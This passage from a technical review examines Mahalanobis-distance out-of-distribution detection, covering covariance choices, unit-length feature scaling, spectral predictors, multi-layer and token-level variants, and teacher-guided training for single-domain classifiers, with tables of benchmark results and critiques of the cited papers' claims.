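Maciejewski and colleagues compared four versions on a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The diagonal version keeps each feature's within-class variance and ignores correlations between features.

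| ID data | OOD data | Euclidean AUROC | Diagonal, per class | Shared matrix | Full matrix, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.00% | 86.59% | 91.13% | 89.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.38% | 86.30% | 78.18% | 85.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.21% | 85.85% | 81.82% | 81.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.29% | 69.77% | 65.65% | 69.42% |

The paper concludes that no version is best throughout, but the shared matrix is the worst on both near-OOD pairs. It is estimated from ten or a hundred times as many images as each class's own matrix, so estimation error cannot be the reason. For the CIFAR-10 network, differences in class shape could plausibly explain the 7.7-point gap between the shared matrix and the per-class ones. The CIFAR-100 comparison is harder to interpret because each class has 500 training images for 1,664 features. A full class matrix therefore has no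 inverse, and the result depends on how the software handled that.

The diagonal version estimates only one variance per feature, so it needs few images, but it misses low-variance directions that come from correlations. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.99, the input that breaks the correlation has a squared distance of about 50 under the full matrix but only 1 under the diagonal one.

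A compromise is to pull each class's matrix towards the shared one. A simple form of the idea uses

$$\frac{n_k\,\Sigma_k + \nu\,\Sigma_W}{n_k+\nu} ,$$

where $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance estimated from the $n_k$ members of class $k$, and $\nu$ controls the strength of the pull. Large classes keep their own shape and small ones borrow most of it from the rest. If $\nu = n_k$ in the numerical example, the first class's variance along $z_3$ becomes about 0.005, and D's squared distance is 2 instead of the 100 it would have under the class's own matrix. Borrowing too much therefore brings back the original error. Linderman and colleagues build this kind of sharing into their Bayesian models through hierarchical priors. On the OpenOOD benchmark, they report improvements especially when classes differ in covariance and have few examples each. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) takes the opposite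 route and changes the features to suit the shared matrix, by scaling them to unit length.

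## Why does the same score work on one model and fail on another?

Mahalanobis distance can perform very differently on two networks that classify about equally well. *Mahalanobis++* tests ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, an OOD dataset cleaned of images from ImageNet classes. At the usual threshold, the detector accepts 31.3% of the NINCO images as in-distribution with features from a ViT-B/16, and 58.2% with features from a SwinV2-B, another transformer. The SwinV2-B is nevertheless the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%). The paper attributes the difference in detection to the lengths of the feature vectors.

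### How feature length distorts the shared covariance

If the features of a class were Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_W$, their squared length would have the mean and variance

$$\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 = \text{Tr}(\Sigma_W) + \|\mu_k\|^2, \qquad \text{Var}\,\|z\|^2 = \sum_i \big(2\lambda_i^2 + 4m_i^2\lambda_i\big),$$

where $m_i$ is the component of $\mu_k$ along the $i$-th eigenvector. When variance is spread over many directions, length hardly varies. With 1,024 independent features of mean zero and equal variance, it would vary by about 2%. The SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, but their lengths vary far more than lengths sampled from the fitted Gaussians, both within classes and from one class average to the next. For the ViT-B/16, the lengths vary roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

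Length matters because a class with longer features usually also has larger deviations from its mean. Suppose two equally frequent classes have 1,024 independent features, and one class is a copy of the other with every feature vector twice as long. Their variances are 1 and 4 in every direction, so the shared variance is 2.5. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to its own class mean then averages 410 for the short class and 1,638 for the long one. The threshold that accepts 95% of all ID inputs is about 1,731, and the ID inputs it rejects all come from the long class. An unfamiliar input near the short class can have four times that class's average squared distance and still be accepted.

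Müller and Hein found this pattern in the SwinV2-B. Its scores rose with feature length for both ID and OOD images, so the detector accepted OOD images with short features. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the OOD features and got worse when they shortened them. Black or single-colour images often produce small activations, which explains why the detector can miss them even though they should be very easy to recognise.

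They also measured how much the variance of individual classes differs from the shared variance. The squared relative difference, averaged over random directions, was 0.26 for the SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT-B/16, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared one by about 50% in the SwinV2-B and 22% in the ViT-B/16.

### Scaling features to unit length

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distance:

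$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|} .$$

This needs no retraining and has no settings to tune. For the SwinV2-B, it reduced the squared variance difference from 0.26 to 0.12 and brought the distribution of deviations closer to a Gaussian. The ID images that the detector wrongly flagged came from 728 classes instead of 634. With 50 validation images per class and a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector with a perfect fit would flag images from about 920 classes, rather than the 1,000 that Müller and Hein treat as ideal.

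The table gives the average FPR95 over all 44 ImageNet models tested on five OOD datasets, and for some individual models. "Augreg" is a training recipe that combines data augmentation with regularisation.

| Model | Original features | Unit-length features |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
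| ViT-B/16, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L/16, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |

Scaling lowered FPR95 for all but the last three models in the table. The contrastively trained ResNet-50 raises the average reduction substantially, but it is still about 6.6 points without that model. The two augreg transformers already had well-behaved feature lengths, so scaling had little to correct and may have discarded useful information. FPR95 for relative Mahalanobis distance also fell, but only from 41.8% to 38.9%.

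As a basic check, Müller and Hein also tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic noise image, counting a failure whenever a detector accepted at least 10% of the images of one kind as in-distribution. With the original features, Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 of the 17 kinds for the SwinV2-B and on 14 for a CLIP transformer. With unit-length features, it failed on none for either network.

In the numerical example, scaling features to unit length makes the detector accept C, because C, at $(9, 0, 0)$, and an input at the first class's mean both become $(1, 0, 0)$. The detector still flags A, whose direction is unusual for the class, and B remains more than nine standard deviations out along $z_3$. In this example, scaling therefore keeps the detector sensitive to low-variance directions but makes it insensitive to movement straight out from the origin.

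### Using the distances to all classes

Mahalanobis scores normally use only the distance to the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, also use the variance of the squared distances across classes. They observed that an ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, whereas an OOD input's distances are more alike. With high values indicating an unfamiliar input, their score is

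$$\min_k M_k(\hat z) - \alpha\,\text{Var}_k\big[M_k(\hat z)\big] .$$

The term $\hat z^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\hat z$ is the same for every class, so it cancels from the variance. Without unit-length scaling, B's displacement would therefore not affect the variance term, just as it does not affect relative Mahalanobis distance. In the example, the variance term would be $64z_1^2$, which is 16 for A and 1,024 for B, D and the class mean.

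Unit length changes this, because a vector that extends further outside the span of the class means must extend less within it. The effect is easiest to see under neural collapse with Euclidean distances. If the class means have length $R$, sum to zero and form equal angles, and $P$ is the projection onto their span, then

$$\text{Var}_k\,\|\hat z-\mu_k\|^2 = \frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\|P\hat z\|^2 .$$

In this idealised case, the variance ranks inputs exactly as NECO does when its principal subspace is the span of the class means.

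Kim and Yoon prove that ID inputs have a higher variance than an OOD input if the OOD input is nearly orthogonal to every class mean. This condition is strict, because the absolute cosine must be below a threshold of at most $1/\sqrt{C-1}$, which is 0.33 for ten classes and 0.03 for 1,000. Abrahao's OOD images had an average cosine of about 0.7 with the closest CIFAR-10 class mean, so the theorem would not apply to most of them. A corollary drops this condition but requires all ID features to lie within the span of the class means. Kim and Yoon call that an idealised limit, and instead checked whether ID features have a larger share of their squared length in the span than OOD features do, on average. They did in all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many features as classes.

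On ImageNet, averaged over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B, the results were as follows:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.24% | 62.86% |
| With unit-length features | 87.75% | 47.42% |
| With unit-length features and the variance term | 88.64% | 44.74% |
| Variance term alone | 59.91% | 88.90% |

Most of the improvement comes from normalizing features to unit length. The variance term added about 1.2 points of AUROC for the ResNet-50 and the Swin-B but only 0.3 for the ViT-B, whose 768 features are too few for 1,000 class means to form equal angles with one another. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ on validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test datasets, so part of the gain may depend on having suitable OOD data for tuning. A ratio variant without $\alpha$ did slightly better on the ResNet-50, which suggests the gain there doesn't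 depend on tuning.

### The same architecture with different training

Networks still differ widely after their features are scaled to unit length. Janiak and colleagues studied why in pre-trained vision transformers, including some trained with labels (ViT, DeiT III), on images with captions (CLIP) and without labels (DINOv2). They estimated the class means and within-class covariance from the ImageNet-1K training set, used its validation set as ID test data, and averaged FPR95 over NINCO, iNaturalist, SSB-Hard, OpenImages-O and Textures.

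Three versions of ViT-B/16 show how much training alone can matter. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

| Training data | Mahalanobis FPR95 | Relative Mahalanobis FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| ImageNet-21k | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1K | 35.7% | 37.6% |

Relative distance helped most when a network had not been fine-tuned on the ID classes, as Ren and colleagues had found. DINOv2 was an exception, with its FPR95 rising from 33.8% to 41.4%. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of how well either score worked. DeiT III classified 83.5% of the validation images correctly and had a Mahalanobis FPR95 of 43.3%. The ViT in the table's last row was only 78.5% accurate but detected OOD images better.

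### Which directions detect OOD images?

Janiak and colleagues next split Mahalanobis distance into terms, one for each eigenvector of the within-class covariance. They ordered the eigenvectors from highest to lowest variance and recomputed FPR95 with only the first $K$ terms, then with only the last $K$, for increasing $K$. The two groups are the same size at each $K$, whereas Kamoi and Kobayashi's 2020 study compared nine components with 503.

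Some networks came close to their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. The ViT trained only on ImageNet-21k got its best result mainly from low-variance directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding can therefore hold beyond small images, but it isn't a general rule.

These directions have low within-class variance, but they could be among those that separate the classes best. A ViT-B has fewer features than ImageNet-1K has classes, so its class means may differ in every direction.

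The study also measured how much larger each term is for OOD inputs on average:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\big[(u_i\cdot(z-\mu_k))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[(u_i\cdot(z-\mu_k))^2\big]\Big) .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the mean of the class that the score selects for each input. A large $S_i$ did not guarantee good detection. One version of BEiT v2, a transformer pre-trained by predicting hidden parts of images, had larger separations in many directions than another version but no better FPR95. This is possible because $S_i$ compares only averages. If one OOD input in 20 adds 100 to a term and the others add nothing, $S_i$ is 5, but the term helps detect only that one input in 20.

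Low-variance directions were also useful on medical images, though the effect was modest. For one pair of datasets in *MaRS*, the ratio of OOD deviation to ID variance was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance part of the residual space as in the high-variance part. *ReMaD* discards low-variance directions as noise. Because networks differ so much, each choice could be right for the features it was applied to.

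### Two measures of the training features

Can the training features alone predict how well Mahalanobis distance will work? Janiak and colleagues propose two measures. The first is local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary within a small neighbourhood. If $r_j(z)$ is the distance from $z$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate $m(z)$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{m(z)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_k(z)}{r_j(z)} .$$

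This counts directions because, if the data fill an $m$-dimensional region evenly, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^m$, so $r_k/r_j$ is about $(k/j)^{1/m}$. The average of $\log(k/j)$ is close to 1 for large $k$, so the right-hand side is about $1/m$ and the estimate is about $m$. Janiak and colleagues use $k = 50$ and average over the dataset. In the numerical example with 5,000 inputs per class, the estimate near a class mean would be between two and three, because the fiftieth neighbour is about 0.2 away and the narrow spread along $z_3$ is only partly visible at that distance.

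The second measure is the slope of the within-class spectrum. It comes from numbering the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and fitting a straight line to their logarithms:

$$\log\lambda_i \approx a + s\,i .$$

A steeper slope means the variances are more unequal. For the example's eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 0.01, $s$ is about −3. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 would not change $s$.

Across models, a lower product $m|s|$ went with a lower FPR95 for ordinary, relative and marginal Mahalanobis distance. The paper's explanation is that $m$ and $|s|$ compensate for each other. Classes must be compact for detection to work when features vary in few directions locally, but they can be looser when the local dimension is higher.

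That explanation doesn't quite fit the result. If a low $m$ required a steep slope and a high $m$ allowed a shallow one, good models would have similar products, not the lowest ones. The slope also doesn't measure how closely a class gathers around its mean, because making every class ten times wider doesn't change it. Janiak and colleagues' lay summary for the ICML conference describes it more accurately as how concentrated each class is along its main directions. A simpler reading of the correlation is that Mahalanobis distance works better when the within-class variances are closer to equal and the data vary in fewer directions locally.

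The correlation is also less secure than it may look. It comes from roughly twenty networks, several of which share an architecture or pre-training data. The study considered ten spectral measures for each of three covariance matrices, plus measures of intrinsic dimension, so some combination was likely to correlate well by chance. A test on networks not used to choose the product would be more convincing.

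### Splitting the score into length and direction

To explain why such measures might predict detection, Janiak and colleagues separate the size of a deviation from its direction. Let $\delta = z - \mu_k$ be the deviation from the nearest class mean, and let $p_i = (u_i\cdot\delta)^2/\|\delta\|^2$ be the share of its squared length along eigenvector $i$. The shares sum to one. Multiplying and dividing each term of the Mahalanobis distance by $\|\delta\|^2$ gives

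$$M_k(z) = \sum_i\frac{(u_i\cdot\delta)^2}{\lambda_i} = \|\delta\|^2\,Q(z), \qquad Q(z) = \sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i} .$$

The score is the squared length of the deviation times $Q$, a weighted average of the inverse eigenvalues that the paper calls the stretch factor.

| Input | Squared length | Stretch factor | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $(0.5, 2, 0)$ | 16.25 | 0.82 | 13.25 |
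| B $(4, 0, 1)$ | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| C $(9, 0, 0)$ | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| D $(4, 0, 0.1)$ | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variation of the score among ID inputs splits exactly:

$$\text{Var}[\log M_k] = \text{Var}[\log\|\delta\|^2] + \text{Var}[\log Q] + 2\,\text{Cov}[\log\|\delta\|^2,\log Q] .$$

The covariance was usually negative because, as in the example, long ID deviations mostly lie along $z_2$, where the inverse variance is only 0.25. The negative term cancels part of the variation from the other two terms.

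If the left-hand side is large, ID scores are widely spread and the threshold is far above a typical ID score, which makes OOD inputs harder to flag. Feature length can increase the spread through the first term, and unequal eigenvalues can increase it through the second. Janiak and colleagues confirmed by intervention that rotating the deviations changes only $Q$, and that giving every input the same shares $p_i$ removes all variation in $Q$. Both results follow from the algebra, so they do not test whether the spread of ID scores explains differences in detection.

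The link between this spread and the two measures is empirical and not very strong. The paper models the spread as a weighted sum of $\log m$, $|s|$ and a measure of how far the log-spectrum departs from a straight line. For each network, it fits the weights to the spread under different scalings of the features. The median rank correlation between the fitted and actual values was 0.54, with an interquartile range of 0.67. That is moderate agreement for a fit tested on the same data it was fitted to, though the paper describes it as high.

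### Radial scaling

Unit-length scaling is one member of a family that Janiak and colleagues call radially scaled normalisation:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta} .$$

Dividing a feature vector $z$ by $\|z\|^\beta$ keeps its direction and changes its length to $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives them unit length. If two vectors have lengths 2 and 8, $\beta = 0.5$ makes the second twice as long as the first instead of four times. With $\beta = -1$, it is 16 times as long. With $\beta = 2$, the lengths become 0.5 and 0.125, so the order is reversed. Only relative lengths matter, because the detector recomputes the class means and covariance after scaling.

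The best $\beta$ between −2 and 2 varied with both the network and the OOD dataset. A rule that uses only ID data cannot always find it, since it must choose the same value for every OOD dataset. Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ as follows:

1. Compute $m|s|$ for each $\beta$ on a grid.
2. Average the values at the two ends of the grid.
3. Select the $\beta$ between the ends whose $m|s|$ differs most from that average.

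The curve usually rises and then falls, so this rule usually selects the *largest* product. For some networks, including some ViTs, the curve has the opposite shape and the rule selects the smallest. If the curve has no clear turning point, the rule again defaults to the largest. Yet across networks, smaller products were associated with better detection. The paper points out that a correlation across models need not determine the best setting within one model. For the same reason, the correlation does not justify the rule, which has to be judged by its results.

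The main comparison covers 12 models, and an appendix extends it to 21. Both columns give average FPR95:

| Score | 12 models | 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, selected scaling | 35.3% | 37.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| Mahalanobis, original features | 37.2% | 40.4% |
| ViM | 38.2% | 37.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1% | 42.3% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 51.6% |

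Selecting $\beta$ improved on unit-length scaling by 0.7 points for the 12 models and 0.4 points for the 21. On the set of 21, ViM was only half a point behind the selected scaling, which beat both fixed choices on 10 of the models.

Two augreg transformers, a ViT-B and a ViT-L, account for nearly three-quarters of the rule's gain over unit-length scaling across the 12 models. Unit-length scaling raised FPR95 by about three points for each, much as Müller and Hein had found, and the rule avoided nearly all of that increase. The rule therefore helped mainly by identifying networks whose feature lengths should be left unchanged. But for a large EVA-02 transformer, it raised FPR95 from 37.0% to 40.2%, while unit-length scaling gave 37.8%.

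Scaling features to unit length helped much less here than in Müller and Hein's study, where it gave an average reduction of 7.6 points. The choice of networks probably explains much of the difference. Müller and Hein included Swin transformers and convolutional networks, which produced some of their largest gains.

### Combining several layers

Different layers of the same network can also have very different feature geometry. *MM++* (Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) scales the features of several layers to unit length, joins them into one vector and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. The joint covariance includes correlations between layers, so an input can stand out because its features at two layers do not normally occur together, even if each would be ordinary alone. Adding up a separate distance for each layer would miss these unusual combinations.

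Hossain and colleagues always include the final feature layer. To choose the others, they compute the entropy of each layer's normalised eigenvalues, which is high when variance is spread evenly, and divide it by the number of features. They then select the layers where this value falls most from one layer to the next, reasoning that the network compresses information there.

This measure depends on layer width, even though it divides entropy by the number of features to correct for it. If variance is spread evenly, entropy is the logarithm of the number of features, so the measure is 0.048 for 96 features and 0.027 for 192. A layer that only doubles the width therefore appears to compress the data. Vision transformers with constant width avoid this problem, but many convolutional and Swin networks change width between stages. Joining layers also increases the number of features, which worsens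 dilution and estimation error. The method uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to reduce estimation error, but this may hide movement along directions that truly have low variance.

### Language models

Janiak and colleagues tested only vision models, so their results don't show whether local dimension and spectral slope predict detection from a language model's hidden states. Training does affect detection in language models too, since fine-tuning BERT greatly improved Mahalanobis distance in Ren and colleagues' experiment. But BERT is small by current standards, and that result may not carry over to large models that generate text. The 2026 test of fDBD used a more current kind of model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but measured boundary distance, not variance-weighted distance.

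A language model produces a feature vector for every token, so a detector also needs a way to combine them. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the token vectors from the second-to-last layer of a guardrail model that classifies inputs as safe or unsafe, then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the closer of the two class means, using a shared covariance. Two class means differ in only one direction, so almost every term in this score measures variation unrelated to their separation. Relative Mahalanobis distance would discard nearly everything except one term.

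Averaging can hide unusual tokens, because two tokens that deviate by five standard deviations in opposite directions have an ordinary average. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead computes a distance for each generated token and averages the distances. It fits the reference distribution to tokens from high-quality answers, because the aim is to recognise untruthful answers rather than unfamiliar inputs.

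For squared distances from a single mean $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$, the difference between the two approaches is exact. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the token vectors and $\bar t$ is their average, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(t_i-\mu) = (\bar t-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar t-\mu) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i-\bar t)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(t_i-\bar t) .$$

The last term is the variance-weighted spread of tokens within the sequence, which a score based on $\bar t$ alone cannot measure. The two approaches also use different covariances. The sequence-level baseline that *AP-OOD* describes fits one Gaussian to the average vectors of the training sequences, and averages usually vary less than single tokens. A direction can therefore have low variance among sequence averages but high variance among tokens. A shift of a whole sequence in that direction would score as unusual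 under the sequence-level covariance but not under the token-level one.

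## What if the features do not register the shift?

Input D, at $(4, 0, 0.1)$, comes from an unfamiliar image, but its features are only one standard deviation from the first class's mean along $z_3$. A detector can miss an unfamiliar input for three reasons, each with a different remedy.

In the first case, the features change clearly but the score gives the change little weight. Euclidean distance misses B for this reason, and a better score solves the problem.

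In the second case, which includes D, the change is real but smaller than the ordinary variation among ID inputs. Suppose a group of OOD inputs consists of ID inputs shifted by 0.1 along $z_3$. Using $z_3$ as the score would separate them from ID inputs with an AUROC of 76%, but requires knowing the direction and sign of the shift. Using $|z_3|$ requires knowing only the direction and gives 64%. Mahalanobis distance uses neither and gives 60%. Small changes can still add up over many directions, and averaging over inputs also helps. The mean $z_3$ of 100 inputs from this group would be ten standard errors from zero.

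In the third case, the features do not change. If the image behind D had features of exactly $(4, 0, 0)$, no function of those features could distinguish it from an ordinary member of the first class. Detecting it would require different features from another layer, another network or another way of training.

### Classifiers trained on one visual domain

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) argues that classifiers come close to the third case when all their training images belong to one visual domain, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. The classes then share properties like staining, texture and sensor characteristics, which would distinguish a tissue slide from a street photograph but don't help distinguish one kind of tissue from another.

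Features lower the cross-entropy loss only by helping to separate the classes, so minimising it does not preserve features that all classes share. Other parts of training then suppress those features. Weight decay penalises the weights needed to compute them, and augmentations such as random colour changes train the network to ignore differences in style. Yang and colleagues call the result domain-sensitivity collapse. Neural collapse is its extreme form.

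They illustrate the argument with a linear model. An input is $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is a label of $1$ or $-1$, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is a nuisance independent of the label. The features are $z = Ax$, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top A x})\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|w\|^2 + \|A\|_F^2\big) ,$$

where $\|A\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. According to the paper, any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ raises the penalty and carries no label information, so the best $A$ has no such part. A shift $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$ then changes the features by $A\delta = 0$.

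The model also assumes that the nuisance is unrelated to the noise along $a$, because a direction without label information can still help to cancel noise. Suppose $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$, with the same noise $n$ in both. The second coordinate is independent of the label, but $x_1 - x_2$ equals the label exactly, so a good classifier uses both coordinates and responds to a shift in $x_2$. Properties that hardly vary within the training domain fit the assumption, since they have little noise to cancel.

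### Bounds on the scores

The theory divides feature space with a projection $P$ onto the leading eigenvectors of the total covariance and a projection $P_\perp = I - P$ onto the residual subspace. It assumes that features have little residual energy (squared length in the residual subspace), so that $\mathbb{E}\|P_\perp z\|^2 \le \tau^2$. It also assumes that ID and OOD features differ by only about $\varepsilon$ within the principal subspace. For nearest-neighbour distance, Yang and colleagues then state the bound

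$$W_1\big(S_{\text{KNN}}(z_{\text{ID}}),\,S_{\text{KNN}}(z_{\text{OOD}})\big) \le L_k\,\varepsilon + 4L_k\,\tau^2 .$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in score needed to turn one distribution of scores into the other. $L_k$ is at most 1, because moving a feature vector changes the distance to its $k$-th neighbour by at most the length of the move. So if ID and OOD features nearly match in the principal subspace and neither group extends far outside it, their neighbour distances are similar.

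The second term is wrong as printed. Suppose all ID features coincide and all OOD features lie 0.1 away from them in the residual subspace. The assumptions then hold with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$, which gives a bound of 0.04. But the neighbour distances are 0 for ID features and 0.1 for OOD features, so $W_1$ is 0.1. The lemma behind the bound concerns squared distances, while the score is an unsquared distance. The same reasoning does support the bound $\varepsilon + \tau + \tau_{\text{OOD}}$, where $\tau_{\text{OOD}}$ is an upper bound on the residual length of OOD features.

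Even a corrected bound gives little information about detection. In the example just given, the two sets of scores differ by only 0.1 but never overlap, so AUROC is 100%. Dividing every feature by 1,000 would make $W_1$ a thousand times smaller without changing the ranking of any input. Detection depends on the difference in scores relative to the spread of ID scores, which the theorem does not address. The paper describes its bounds as diagnostic rather than tight.

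The bound for energy and maximum softmax probability is

$$W_1\big(S(\ell_{\text{ID}}),\,S(\ell_{\text{OOD}})\big) \le \|W\|_{\text{op}}\,\varepsilon + L_S\,\eta\,\tau, \qquad \eta = \|WP_\perp\|_{\text{op}} .$$

Here $\|W\|_{\text{op}}$ is the most that a unit step in feature space can change the logits, and $\eta$ is the most that a unit step in the residual subspace can change them. $L_S$ is at most 1 for energy and 2 for maximum softmax probability. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on small residuals. If $\eta$ is zero, the residual subspace lies in the classifier's null space, so moving within it does not change the logits.

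Mahalanobis distance needs separate treatment, since it magnifies small residuals. Yang and colleagues consider the version with shrinkage,

$$M_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top(\Sigma_c+\kappa I)^{-1}(z-\mu_c) ,$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance for class $c$. Shrinkage caps every direction's weight at $1/\kappa$, so the residual subspace contributes at most $\|P_\perp(z-\mu_c)\|^2/\kappa$. If OOD features have as little residual energy as ID features, this is on the order of $\tau^2/\kappa$. They conclude that Mahalanobis distance fails for the same geometric reason as the other scores.

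Whether the limit matters in practice depends on $\kappa$. With $\tau^2 = 0.01$, the limit is 0.01 for $\kappa = 1$ but 10,000 for $\kappa = 10^{-6}$, which is too large to matter. Lightly regularised Mahalanobis distance has difficulty detecting a small residual only if the residual is small compared with the ID variance in the same directions, whereas the theory assumes that it is small in absolute terms.

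### Measurements on eight datasets

The experiments use ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained on one of eight single-domain datasets with about a third of the classes withheld. Images from the withheld classes serve as OOD data from the same domain. The OOD data from other domains consists of digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, chest X-rays, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

To measure collapse, Yang and colleagues compute the effective rank of the total covariance,

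$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i\log\hat\lambda_i\Big), \qquad \hat\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j} .$$

The effective rank equals $m$ when $m$ directions share the variance equally and the others have none. The paper calls collapse severe when the effective rank is close to the number of training classes. It treats OOD inputs as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. The last two columns of the table give FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance and OOD images from other domains. "Teacher" refers to the training method described below.

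| Dataset | Training classes | Within-class share of variance | Effective rank, ordinary | Effective rank, teacher | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 6 | 0.9% | 5.2 | 12.1 | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Food | 67 | 2.0% | 65.3 | 117.1 | 52.2% | 35.2% |
| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 2.8% | 6.2 | 18.0 | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 6.5% | 8.1 | 15.9 | 13.7% | 1.8% |
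| Tissue (kidney microscopy) | 5 | 7.2% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 65.1% | 4.5 | 47.0 | 30.2% | 31.7% |
| Garbage | 6 | 77.2% | 79.0 | 64.9 | 14.5% | 17.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 89.5% | 307.9 | 389.3 | 46.5% | 33.9% |

Six of the eight networks have an effective rank close to the number of classes, although they have 2,048 features. In those six, the first 64 principal components contain at least 98% of the variance. The variance for Garbage and Rocks is spread over many more directions, which the paper attributes to greater variety within their classes. Yoga has a low effective rank even though most of its variance is within classes, so the dominant directions do not necessarily separate the classes.

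The measurements show that variance is concentrated, but how concentrated it is does not predict where Mahalanobis distance fails. Tissue and Fashion are severely collapsed and have the lowest error rates under ordinary training, while the Rocks network has by far the highest effective rank and one of the worst error rates. This may be partly because effective rank hardly depends on low-variance directions. In the numerical example, effective rank is 1.63 whether the variance along $z_3$ is 0.01 or zero, even though B stands out only along $z_3$.

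### Training with a DINOv2 teacher

The proposed remedy, Teacher-Guided Training, gives the classifier a second task. The teacher is a frozen DINOv2, the self-supervised vision transformer, which learned from images of many domains. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the teacher's features for the training images, and subtract their overall mean.
2. Remove the directions in which the teacher's class means differ. What remains describes variation unrelated to the classes.
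3. Attach a small extra network to the classifier's features and train it to predict the direction of this remainder, alongside the usual classification task.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra network after training.

The loss is cross-entropy plus $\lambda_{\text{TGT}}(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the predicted and actual remainders and $\lambda_{\text{TGT}} = 1$ in the main experiments. The trained classifier needs no more computation than an ordinary one, and the method uses no OOD images.

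Subtracting the teacher's overall mean removes what all the training images have in common, so the second task gives the classifier no information about it. The classifier learns features that track variation within the domain, and the method relies on those features also responding to other domains.

On OOD data from other domains, the paper reports that FPR95 fell by an average of 11.61 points for Mahalanobis distance, 10.78 for ViM and 12.87 for nearest-neighbour distance. Its results table shows a slightly smaller reduction for nearest neighbours, 12.27 points (from 34.98% to 22.71%). The discrepancy is larger for Mahalanobis distance. The table of averages lists a fall from 25.55% to 13.94%, but the results for individual datasets average 22.5% before and 15.6% after, a reduction of only 6.9 points.

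Food, Colon, EuroSAT and Rocks account for nearly all the improvement in Mahalanobis distance. The paper's claim that error falls in proportion to the gain in effective rank is based on a plot of five datasets that omits Food, Yoga and Garbage. On Yoga, effective rank rose tenfold but Mahalanobis distance did not improve, and results varied widely across splits. On Garbage, effective rank fell and the error rate rose. Gains for logit-based scores were also uneven. The energy score's average FPR95 fell from 52.69% to 41.73%, but on Fashion it rose from 15.8% to 53.7%.

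Classification accuracy rose on five datasets, most on Rocks (7.7 points), and dropped noticeably only on Yoga (4.1 points). Supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, did worse than ordinary training, with an average FPR95 of 32.02% using Mahalanobis distance.

### What the teacher can and cannot detect

With frozen DINOv2 features and no classifier, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 1.09% on other domains and 81.21% on unseen classes from the same domain. To flag 95% of the withheld tissue types in Colon, the detector had to flag all the known ones too. Its AUROC there was 28.6%, which means it generally scored the unseen types as more familiar than the known ones.

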